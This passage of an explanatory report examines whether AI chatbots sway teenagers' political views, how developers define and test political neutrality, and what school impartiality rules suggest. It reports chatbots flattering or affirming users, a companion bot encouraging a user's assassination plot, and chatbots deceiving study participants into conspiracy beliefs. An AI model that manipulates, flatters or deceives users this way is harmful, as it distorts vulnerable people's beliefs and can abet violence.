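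A study of minors normally needs a parent's consent as well as the adolescent's agreement. Many parents would refuse to let researchers try to change their child's politics, and the children of those who agreed might not be typical. Telling families exactly what the chatbot would argue could put the teenagers on their guard. Velez and colleagues told their adult participants only that they might see persuasive content, but withholding the details would be much harder to justify with minors.

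The safeguards in adult studies don't fully solve these problems. In the experiments on voters, researchers told participants that they were talking to an AI, explained the study afterwards and randomized the direction of persuasion so that opinions would not shift overall, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). Randomizing the direction protects the electorate as a whole, but it doesn't help a girl whom a chatbot has moved 10 points to the left that someone else was moved 10 points to the right.

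Researchers could also try to undo the effect. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the researchers told participants when the chatbot had deceived them, then gave them a second conversation in which it corrected every false claim. But researchers studying lasting influence couldn't do this straight away, because they would then be unable to measure how much of the effect remained a year later. If adolescents are more impressionable, such a study would be more useful but also harder to defend.

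### Reasons to expect more influence

The best reason to expect chatbots to influence adolescents more than adults is that adolescents' attitudes are less settled. Adults' attitudes also shifted most on issues they had thought little about. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when ChatGPT disputed people's answers to moral dilemmas. People who had found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their answer, and in one of the two dilemmas, so were those who had felt less confident.

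Younger adolescents also seem to be worse at judging sources. Simply Psychology's *Adolescents' epistemic vigilance towards online sources* describes a study in which older adolescents were better than younger ones at mistrusting web sources that contained errors. Many participants judged a source by its appearance rather than its accuracy. Chatbot answers lack even that weak clue, since good and bad ones look the same.

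Repetition may also affect adolescents more than adults. Leiden University's *How adolescents can become resilient to digital misinformation* (2025) explains that teenagers are still learning to weigh evidence and often rely on intuition and familiarity, so a claim they have seen several times can seem trustworthy. If this applies to chatbots, each slanted answer might make the next one more convincing, and small influences would accumulate faster than they seem to in adults. However, the research behind this account, *Understanding the impact of misinformation on adolescents* (Ma, Sultan and colleagues, 2026), concerns social media, where friends and influencers pass claims on. The paper reports that most studies of susceptibility to misinformation have been on adults, and it proposes a programme of research to fill the gap.

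The type of conversation may matter as much as the user's age. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) summarizes evidence that adolescents can reason well in neutral situations but take more risks when social feedback, strong emotions or immediate rewards are involved. A teenager who calmly compares two sets of wage figures for homework might be much easier to influence an hour later, if she has just fallen out with her friends and wants to know who is to blame.

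### Chatbots that talk like a best friend

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested which style of chatbot young adolescents prefer. They had 284 Americans aged 11 to 15, along with a parent of each, read two short conversations about a student whose ideas for a group project had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot talked like a best friend and ended with "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it was kind but said that AI doesn't have feelings, and it gave only general information about what helps in such situations. Both versions encouraged the student to speak to the group.

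Of the adolescents who liked at least one of the chatbots, 67% preferred the friend-like version, 14% preferred the plainer version and 19% liked both equally. Among parents, 53% preferred the friend-like version and 29% the plainer one. Kim and colleagues describe the parents as choosing for their child rather than for themselves, so this gap is not good evidence that the age groups differ in taste.

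The adolescents felt much closer to the friendly chatbot (3.62 versus 2.83 on a five-point scale) and trusted it a little more (3.95 versus 3.64). They did not find it significantly more helpful. Within this narrow age range, younger adolescents trusted it slightly more than older ones did.

The friend-like chatbot appealed most to adolescents who were having a harder time. Those who preferred it scored 46.6 for the quality of their family relationships, as rated by a parent, compared with 51.9 for those who preferred the plainer version (on a scale with an average of 50 and an SD of 10). Those who preferred the friend-like chatbot also reported more stress (55.8 compared with 51.6) and anxiety (51.3 compared with 44.9). Their relationships with other young people were worse than those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally. Depressive symptoms did not clearly differ between the groups.

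The adolescents only read scripted conversations, none of which was about politics, so the experiment shows what they like but not what would change their minds. Liking and trust may have little to do with persuasion. Tamura and colleagues found that general trust in AI did not predict who was persuaded by its arguments, and AIhub attributes chatbots' persuasive power to their messages rather than to belief in AI's authority. Friendliness might still increase a chatbot's influence indirectly, by leading lonely teenagers to spend more time with it and discuss more subjects.

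Some researchers believe that adolescents are also less critical of what chatbots tell them. One, quoted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, argues that they are more likely to trust and act on a chatbot's answers because they are still developing critical thinking and a sense of identity. This is a plausible interpretation of a survey about harmful experiences with chatbots, but testing it would require an experiment with both adolescents and adults.

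### The few who drift towards extremism

Researchers who study extremism also consider isolation a risk factor. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds* (Kunst, Obaidi and colleagues, 2026) reviews how AI might contribute to political violence and divides the process into four stages. First, social media algorithms expose someone to extreme content. Personalized feeds and group recommendations then reinforce their interest. In the third stage, the person comes to feel part of an extremist community, and in the fourth, a very small number of people commit violence. People can stop, go back or leave at any point.

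Conversational AI matters most in the third stage. A human friend, even a fellow extremist, may hesitate or show fear, but an AI companion can agree indefinitely. Nobody else sees the conversation, either. The review's main example is a young man in the United Kingdom who exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he named Sarai. The companion encouraged his plot to assassinate a public figure.

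Kunst and colleagues consider it well supported that chatbots tend to affirm their users, but they consider the evidence that this leads people to violence over time mostly anecdotal. They also cite experimental evidence that chatbots which consistently validate people's views make those views more extreme and make people overconfident. This conflicts with the earlier finding that chatbots instructed to strengthen people's beliefs did not raise people's confidence, so it remains unclear when agreement hardens an opinion.

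The review says very little about adolescents and explicitly excludes ordinary opinions on policy. In Science Norway's *How young people become extreme online*, Kunst describes young people as especially vulnerable because they are still searching for an identity and a place in society. The article also points out that social media algorithms treat all ages alike but young people spend much more time on social media, which would increase their exposure rather than their susceptibility. In one of its examples, boys of 12 and 13 met in a TikTok group, moved to the chat platform Discord and within days were planning violence against paedophiles. They seem to have encouraged one another without a chatbot's help.

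Obaidi says in *Artificial intelligence may accelerate the path to radicalisation* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) that AI may amplify radicalization in people who are already isolated, insecure or aggrieved, but does not create it from nothing. An effect limited to such people would barely show up in ordinary persuasion experiments. If a chatbot moved one teenager in a thousand by 60 points on a 100-point scale and left the others unchanged, the average would move by only 0.06 points.

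### Reasons to expect less

Many adolescents find politics boring, which makes them somewhat harder to influence, at least when they can copy an assistant's answer without taking it in. Boredom protects them less when an assignment makes them read closely.

Parents and friends also compete strongly with chatbots for influence over adolescents. *The Role of Harm, Misinformer Age, and Information Scrutiny* (Farooq, Rutland and McGuire, 2026) describes adolescents as preferring trusted peers to credible sources. In the study, those who scrutinized information less gave more weight to their relationship with a peer who was misinforming them. A friend's opinion may easily outweigh a chatbot's answer if adolescents treat the chatbot as a reference book, but their preference for trusted peers could make it more influential if they treat it as a friend.

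Family and friends protect some adolescents more than others. *Mental health, well-being, and adolescent extremism* examined 550 possible predictors of susceptibility to extremism, and relationships with parents and peers were among the most important. In Kim and colleagues' study, adolescents who preferred the best-friend chatbot tended to have weaker family relationships. A chatbot might therefore have little influence on most teenagers but more on those with fewer people to contradict it.

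Evidence from adults of different ages does not clearly show that younger people are easier to persuade. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 considered two versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about sacrificing one person to save five. In the first, a switch diverts a runaway trolley towards one person, and in the second, someone has to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. After answering, participants watched a recording of ChatGPT arguing for the opposite answer and then answered again.

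| Dilemma | Aged 19–28 who reversed their answer | Aged 65–83 who reversed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 13 of 56 (23%) | 29 of 74 (39%) |
| Footbridge | 18 of 56 (32%) | 30 of 74 (41%) |

The older group gave way more often in both cases, even though they had been more confident in their first answers. But the evidence for an overall age difference was weak. If age made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.08), above the usual 5% threshold. How much people changed their ratings differed significantly by age only in the switch dilemma.

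The groups also differed in their experience with chatbots. About 84% of the younger participants had used one before, compared with 12% of the older ones, who may have been more impressed by ChatGPT because it was new to them. The researchers had not preregistered the study. They also had nobody answer twice without seeing a counterargument, so some participants might have reversed their answers on second thought even without ChatGPT.

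A 21-year-old university student is also a poor substitute for a 13-year-old. Susceptibility might be high in early adolescence, fall in adulthood and rise again in old age. If so, comparing younger and older adults would not show how easily teenagers are influenced. The 707-issue experiment could measure age differences among adults far more precisely than a study of 130 people, but it included nobody under 18 either.

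### What would differ even if teenagers were no easier to persuade

Chatbots can reach people long before they first vote. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) cites an Irish survey in which 55% of primary-school children aged 8 to 12 had used one. A child who starts at 8 will have used chatbots for ten years by 18. Parties have little reason to campaign to people who can't vote, so for much of that time she may hear few organized arguments against the chatbots' answers. Adults who formed most of their political views before chatbots existed can compare those answers with what they already think.

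Parents also see less of these conversations than of most earlier influences. Ruth's father can tell her when he disagrees with a news report they are watching together, and he can read the section on wages in her textbook, but he will probably never read her chatbot conversations. Kunst and colleagues similarly think extremism is harder to detect in a private conversation than on social media, where other people can see it and object. Giving parents full access would have a drawback, though, because the same privacy lets a teenager ask about religion or sexuality when she would be afraid to ask at home.

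Adolescents who use a chatbot for homework may also come to trust it as they would a tutor. Suppose it has helped Ruth with algebra fifty times, and her teacher has marked nearly all the answers correct. She has good reason to trust it on algebra, but she may also start to trust it on the minimum wage, where nothing will quickly show her that an answer is slanted. An adult who uses a chatbot at work could make the same mistake, but is less used to learning whole subjects from a single source. No study has yet tested whether being right about mathematics makes a chatbot more persuasive about politics, and there is reason to doubt it, because trust and persuasion are only weakly linked in adults.

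A few companies answer a large share of a generation's questions. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a 2025 survey in which 59% of American teenagers used ChatGPT, 23% used Google's Gemini and 20% used Meta AI. No teacher or newspaper reaches that many of them. A student who hears only one side from her teacher may hear the other from a friend at a different school. But if both have read similar answers from ChatGPT, they may not notice what those answers left out.

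### Small shifts that add up and large ones that cancel

Suppose that 1,000 teachers each influence their own class's opinion of the minimum wage. A typical teacher moves the class by 5 points on a 100-point scale, but some push left and others right, independently of one another. Most of this cancels out when the classes are combined. The typical size of the average shift that remains is

s / √n = 5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.16 points

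where s is the typical push and n is the number of independent pushes. Now suppose that one chatbot moves every class 1 point to the left. Each student moves only a fifth as far, but the average moves a full point, about six times as much as it did with the teachers. Adding more classes makes the teachers' combined effect smaller still, while the chatbot's stays the same.

Even a very small shift could matter in a close vote if it moved opinions in the same direction. The eight-week stealth campaign by Velez and colleagues moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. If opinions in a cohort follow a bell curve and split evenly on a proposal, a shift of that size would raise support from 50% to about 51.4%, or about 14,000 more supporters among a million young people. If equally small shifts went in random directions, nearly as many people might switch sides, but total support would barely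 change.

This calculation uses an effect measured in adults that was barely distinguishable from zero. It also assumes that the chatbot leans the same way for everyone, that the shift lasts until people vote and that nothing offsets it.

Popular presidents, national television and state textbooks have already pushed whole generations in the same direction. The influence of individual teachers would not fully cancel out either if most teachers leaned the same way. Chatbots would add another common influence, which a private company could alter for millions of teenagers at once.

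The cohort's average is also only one way to judge the harm. If one teacher manipulates a teenager into moving 20 points to the right and another teacher moves someone else 20 points to the left, the two shifts may cancel out in an election, but the first teenager has still been wronged.

### What teenagers could gain

Small benefits could also add up across a generation. If a chatbot corrected a common misunderstanding about how elections work, teenagers as a group could become better informed even if each learned only a little. The openness that makes adolescents vulnerable to slanted answers would also help them learn from fair ones. Neugnot-Cerioli argues that because adolescents are so responsive to feedback, they may benefit especially from AI that supports their own thinking, for instance by helping them find information or rehearse a difficult conversation.

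A chatbot could also introduce teenagers to views they don't hear at home. A teenager whose parents oppose a higher minimum wage, for example, may rarely have heard a good case for one. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two randomized experiments, with 811 and 838 American adults, in which chatbots reduced polarization on contentious issues. The effects persisted after a month. Overall, the chatbots did about as well as paid human partners or a written text, but they improved some measures of how people felt about the other side that those alternatives did not. It is unknown whether adolescents would respond the same way.

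Chatbots might add most to the political knowledge of teenagers whose families never discuss politics, if those teenagers ask about it. Similarly, American civics courses in the 1960s seemed to help mainly students for whom the material was new. Chatbots could also lead people to human experts instead of replacing them. In the Chinese vaccine trial, 49% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others.

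These benefits depend on a chatbot that will disagree with the adolescent. According to Neugnot-Cerioli, adolescents learn to revise their beliefs partly by finding that other people don't react as they expected, and a chatbot that always reassures them gives them less of that practice. If Ruth writes that a $15 minimum wage would obviously be a disaster, she will learn more from a reply that explains why many economists and restaurant workers disagree than from one that praises her reasoning.

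## What is a politically neutral chatbot, and how is neutrality tested?

"Politically neutral" can mean at least five different things, and a chatbot's answer can't always satisfy all five. Each developer's test measures only some of them, so a chatbot can score well on one test and still show a clear political lean on another.

### Five meanings and one question

Suppose Ruth's next assignment asks whether laws requiring voters to show identification are fair. Supporters say the laws prevent fraud, while opponents say they turn away eligible people who don't have the right documents. A chatbot could try to be neutral in several ways.

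| Meaning of neutrality | What the chatbot would do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Tell Ruth it doesn't discuss disputed political questions | She gets no help |
| Equal space | Write one paragraph for each side | A weak argument gets as much room as a strong one |
| Same standard | Demand equally good evidence for claims about fraud and claims about lost votes | One side may come out looking worse |
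| Following the evidence | Report what studies have found about fraud and turnout | No study can show what is fair |
| Leaving opinion unmoved | Give an answer that leaves students' average opinion where it was | Students can't learn anything that would change that average |

Suppose good studies had shown that one side's main factual claim was false. A chatbot that followed the evidence would tell Ruth so and would no longer treat the two sides as equally strong. Its answer would probably also change opinions. If 60 of 100 students supported the laws before reading it and 50 did afterwards, the chatbot would have moved opinion by 10 percentage points without getting a fact wrong or leaving one out. It would have failed the last test in the table because it did what the fourth requires.

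The chatbot can remove some of the conflict by separating facts from values. It can follow the evidence on how much fraud occurs and how many eligible voters lack documents, and set out both sides on whether stopping a few fraudulent votes justifies a small burden on many people. But it still has to choose what to put first and what to leave out, and much of the slant that auditors find is in choices like these.

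### Is neutrality impossible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no chatbot can fully achieve it. The ideal rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. No point between left and right is neutral, because moderate views are also a political position. Staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. It may also be impossible to confirm that a chatbot is neutral, because the consequences of its answers are uncertain and nobody can fully know its developers' intentions.

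Neutrality is also technically difficult to achieve. Training can introduce slant, and because a model's answers vary, a model that was neutral on average would still sometimes give a slanted reply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded that no company's model is "fully politically balanced in every reply".

Without a neutral midpoint, a chatbot's views cannot fall halfway between the parties, but it can still hold both parties to the same standard of evidence. A football referee likewise accepts the rules of the game without favouring either team. Fisher and colleagues mention a similar objection themselves, that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept that this neutrality rests on values such as tolerance.

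The argument about consequences also seems too strong. The persuasion experiments estimate effects only for the groups tested, but those estimates are enough to distinguish a large effect from a small one.

The argument about silence is harder to answer. If a chatbot won't discuss voter identification, Ruth will probably fall back on what her parents or friends think. The refusal treats both sides alike, but which side benefits depends on where she lives.

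Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree." In a single reply, a chatbot can refuse, say something related without answering, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label its bias. Across all its replies, it can treat every user alike, mirror each user's own leaning, or come with a published account of its biases. Across the market, users can choose between chatbots that lean different ways.

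They compare the eight approaches on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control, and none does well on all five. Treating every user alike comes closest, falling short only on user control because it rules out tailored answers.

Mirroring a user's opinions is an odd form of neutrality because it is hard to distinguish from sycophancy, and Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that it may reinforce people's biases. It also doesn't work for a 15-year-old who has no opinion to mirror.

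Most models leaned liberal in early 2025, but there are now some signs of a market of chatbots with different political leanings. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ordered models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time. OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Even if the consumer products differ as much, a teenager who uses only one gets no balance from the other.

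### Who decides what is settled?

To present all reasonable viewpoints, a chatbot needs a way to decide which ones are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the idea of reasonableness from the philosopher John Rawls, who deliberately left it vague. One of their hard cases is whether human activity causes climate change. Giving both answers equal space would mislead users about the science. But treating the case for a carbon tax as equally settled would mean taking a side on policy.

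In one experiment, researchers decided in advance that chatbots should answer questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights directly, without balancing viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly by this standard because it gave several viewpoints on 69% of these questions and avoided 17%. GPT-4o answered 65% directly. These results depend on which questions the researchers thought needed direct answers. The declaration includes a right to paid holidays, for example, and someone who considers that a matter for political debate might prefer Claude's approach. GPT-4o also classified all the answers, including its own, and human checkers agreed with its classifications only 75% of the time.

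Developers are also vague about which questions call for balance. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as bias only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". Scientists can supply a consensus on what is warming the planet, but moral questions have no comparable group of experts, so a moral consensus can only be what most people in some place and time believe.

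Users, rather than companies, could decide what counts as neutral. Andrew Hall, who helped run the audit in which Americans compared chatbots' answers, suggests in an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure how slanted people find their models and adjust them accordingly. But a chatbot adjusted this way might become vaguer about facts that one side dislikes.

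Which political questions are open also varies by country. If a chatbot based its answers on the American debate, it would tell a British student that the principle of public health care is more disputed than it is in Britain.

Models can look neutral by a country's own standards. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write roughly 148,000 texts on 107 political issues and compared them with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok was the exception, on migration, crime and gender. But an answer near the middle in Sweden may be well to the left in Texas, so one set of answers can't be centrist everywhere.

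### OpenAI's definition and test

OpenAI sets out its general policy on how its models should behave in its Model Spec, which gives priority to OpenAI's rules, then to instructions from the business deploying the model, then to the user's. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that businesses and users can override most of the guidelines. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the rules in the 2025 version. Users can override some of them, including the rules to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. A separate rule forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views.

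OpenAI's models will therefore answer Ruth's political questions objectively unless she, or the company behind her homework app, asks for something else. OpenAI gives people this control partly because it doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society. That would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", as *Our approach to the Model Spec* puts it.

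In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of whether its models meet this standard. The test used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. In the neutral version on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user complains that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

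GPT-5 then scored each reply from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), looking for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

By this definition, declining to answer is usually a form of bias rather than a way to avoid it.

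The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. The models did well on neutral questions, worse on charged ones, and worst on strongly charged liberal ones.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. The figure is so low partly because most replies have nothing to do with politics. Suppose politics is the main subject of 0.5% of replies, about the share among Claude's American conversations in spring 2026. If all the biased replies were among those, the estimate would allow for bias in up to one political reply in 50:

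0.01% / 0.5% = 2%

If politics comes up in 5.75% of replies, as in the broader count of Claude conversations, the limit is about 0.17%. Both figures are still low, but the grader was an OpenAI model and might not detect a slant it shared with the models it graded.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test for unequal treatment, published in November 2025, has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help with opposing political positions, such as Democratic and Republican health policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether a model's two answers had similar depth, engagement and evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

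Anthropic has repeated the test on newer models and reported the results in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) and the *System Card* (2026) for its 5.1 models.

| Model | Developer | Published | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | November 2025 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | November 2025 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 94% |
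| GPT-5 | OpenAI | November 2025 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | November 2025 | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | September 2026 | 98.3% |

Anthropic produced the scores for models from its competitors Google, xAI, OpenAI and Meta, and it did not test all the models under the same conditions. It ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their standing instructions but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. The two Mythos models also ran without them. Anthropic has found that such instructions can noticeably affect the result. It has also updated the test over time, so small differences between scores from different dates mean little.

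The choice of grader seems to matter less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of replies was even-handed, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two models differed most when grading Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

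Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 mainly by treating the two sides more equally when users asked for humorous political stories or asked it to convince them of something. It also refused fewer requests (2.1%, down from 5.1%). The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a machine-run website, gives Anthropic's October even-handedness figure for its 5.5 models as 99%. At scores this close to the maximum, the test can show little further improvement, and any remaining slant is probably of a kind it doesn't measure.

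A chatbot could score 100% for treating opposing requests equally and still give Ruth a one-sided answer. If she asks for an essay against a $15 minimum wage and a classmate asks for one in favour, the test requires the two essays to be equally good, but neither has to mention the other side. Anthropic measures separately how often a chatbot acknowledges opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate in the first round, at only 46% of its replies.

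Paired requests may also miss a preference that appears only when a model has to choose. This might be why Grok 4 scored 96% while a later version of Grok picked Republicans in nine races out of ten, although the two versions may simply differ.

### What the companies' tests leave out

Both companies mainly scored single replies to single prompts. That misses any drift over a long conversation, like the one in ISD's study of extremism.

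Standard tests also use a model with no memory of the user, and memory can change an answer. In CITP's audit, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked ChatGPT whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer favoured neither party with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democrat and received the most pro-Democratic rating possible. The audit's only other outright recommendation also came with memory on. Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, reports that French and other European regulators are bringing in data specialists to develop new ways of auditing chatbots. To measure the effect of memory, auditors would need access to real accounts, or to made-up accounts with a long history.

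These tests only partly cover homework. Anthropic's requests include persuasive essays, which are close to what a student might ask for. But OpenAI took its topics from American party platforms and current cultural disputes, so its test probably doesn't ask whether the New Deal ended the Depression. OpenAI also left out answers that rely on web search.

Finally, both tests focus on American politics. OpenAI's early results suggest that the same kinds of bias appear outside the US, but a test built on American disputes can't show whether a chatbot is fair about Scottish independence or India's caste quotas. Anthropic has published its questions and grading instructions, so researchers in other countries could write their own versions.

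### Judging influence by what deliberation would do

None of these tests measures how the user's opinions change. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measure this in *DeliberationBench*, but don't require chatbots to leave opinions unchanged. They think influence can be good if it resembles how citizens' opinions change when they inform themselves and talk to people who disagree with them.

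The standard Hewitt and colleagues use is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, then survey them again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind. The researchers therefore describe their benchmark as judging the process by which views change, without deciding in advance which direction is right.

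The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting rules, energy and AI chatbots. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed some of the proposals, in conversations that averaged ten minutes, and the rest talked about travel. The instructions encouraged people to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and nobody told the models to persuade.

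Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. Chance alone would produce a link this strong about 2% of the time for the proposals on American politics and 1% for those on chatbots. The link did not appear among people who had talked about travel. The six models had similar effects, although people's ratings of the conversations differed quite a bit between models, and they liked GPT-5's least.

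People's views moved closer together after deliberation in the original polls, but not after the chatbot conversations. In the polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the chatbot conversations, the gap was essentially unchanged and individuals' views had spread slightly further apart, though that spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason, because a chatbot may agree with people more readily than a political opponent would, but they did not test this.

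The benchmark also measures process less directly than its description suggests. It compares people's final opinions, and a chatbot could produce the same changes by flattering people or overwhelming them with claims. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers not to train models to score well on it.

A strong correlation between a chatbot's effects and those of deliberation also would not rule out a constant push to one side. Suppose deliberation changed support for three left-wing proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and a chatbot changed it by −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot moved opinion half a point further left than deliberation did on every proposal.

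The standard will also need regular updating. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the polls, and half of their 12 topics concern chatbots themselves. All the data are American, and the researchers acknowledge that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy. Still, only their test, of these, could show whether a balanced-looking answer moves people in a way they might endorse after hearing both sides in person.

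### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025, the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required the AI models that the US government buys to be ideologically neutral. Hewitt and colleagues cite the order as one reason concerns about biased models now have legal weight for developers. Fortune reported that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness that November, as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

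A government that buys only neutral models needs a definition of neutrality, and which companies qualify can depend on the definition it chooses. Grok 4 and Gemini did well on Anthropic's paired prompts, while Llama 4 did badly. If officials instead tested models by ordering them to name a candidate, Grok and GPT would both look strongly partisan, in opposite directions. A different test could favour models that refuse political questions, although OpenAI's test penalises refusals.

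Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', so American law limits how far the government can dictate what a chatbot tells the public. The government probably has more freedom in choosing what to buy. The order covers only those purchases, so it does not govern what a chatbot tells Ruth at home. It could still affect the answers she gets if a company finds it easier to offer the government and the public the same model than to maintain two.

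## How should developers set political defaults for users under 18?

A chatbot's political default is how it handles political questions when neither the user nor the business deploying it has specified otherwise. Nobody seems to have compared different defaults on adolescents, but schools have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Their rules offer more guidance than companies' current protections for minors, which mostly concern self-harm, sex and emotional dependence.

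### What teachers may say

In 1976, when German educators were sharply divided over how to teach politics, the state of Baden-Württemberg's civic education agency held a conference in Beutelsbach. *The Beutelsbach Consensus* (Reinhardt, 2016) describes the three principles that came out of it. Teachers must not overwhelm students with opinions in a way that stops them forming their own judgement. They must present as controversial whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics. They must also help students work out where their own interests lie and how to act on them. German civics teachers came to accept all three principles.

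The consensus does not forbid teachers to express a view. Reinhardt, who taught civics, thinks a teacher need only moderate when the students already disagree. If they all agree, the teacher should introduce the missing points of view. If they are bored, the teacher may provoke them with a real or pretended opinion and explain the tactic later.

In England, section 406 of the *Education Act 1996* requires local authorities, governors and head teachers to forbid "the promotion of partisan political views" in lessons. Section 407 requires them to take reasonably practicable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views whenever political issues come up.

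The Department for Education's *Political impartiality in schools* (2022) explains what impartiality means in practice. Teachers don't have to give every view equal time, but where practical they should cover at least two significantly different ones. They don't have to include claims that humans aren't changing the climate, but they should treat the choice of climate policies as open. Presenting a partisan view as undisputed fact can count as promoting it. Teachers may give their own opinions, but because pupils tend to trust and respect them, the department advises against it unless they are confident that it won't amount to promotion.

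Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy studied how American high schools handle the same problem, in research that ran from 2005 to 2009 and involved 1,001 students (Michigan Public, 2015). *Should Teachers Share Their Political Views in the Classroom?* (McAvoy, 2023) reports that in one survey of 518 students, 79% thought it was fine for social studies teachers to share their opinions in class. Even students who favoured sharing felt strongly that teachers should not push their views. *The Political Classroom*, a Crooked Timber blog post about the research, reports that students believed their teachers' disclosures had no effect on them. This is weak evidence that the disclosures had no effect, because people may not notice what has influenced them.

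Hess and McAvoy conclude that no single rule suits every classroom and that teachers should decide case by case, considering the students' ages, the mix of views in the room and the purpose of the lesson.

### Which rules suit a chatbot

The ban on overwhelming students applies almost literally to chatbots. They seem to have been more persuasive than expert debaters mainly because they made many claims quickly, more than a 15-year-old could weigh in a few minutes. Keeping political answers short and slow by default might therefore reduce chatbots' influence, although very short answers can also leave out the opposing side.

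The duty to present controversy addresses slant more directly than a ban on opinions would. McAvoy describes an economics teacher who says in a lecture that all the indicators show the economy has improved under President Obama, and that anyone who disagrees doesn't know what they are talking about. She probably thinks she is stating a fact, but while growth and employment had improved since 2009, wages for the lowest-paid 40% of workers had been flat since the 1980s. Hess and McAvoy call such remarks "political seepage", and found that students in the same class often disagreed about whether their teacher had shared a view. Much of the slant in chatbots' answers is similar, and a chatbot could make the same remark about the economy while obeying an instruction to give no opinions.

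Teachers' freedom to share opinions is harder to extend to a chatbot. McAvoy imagines a teacher wearing a Hillary Clinton button to school in 2016. If her colleagues wear a variety of buttons, students see one view among many, but if every teacher wears the same one, the school appears to have taken a side. A chatbot with millions of teenage users resembles the second school. It is also not a citizen with political rights, or an adult whose political engagement students might want to copy.

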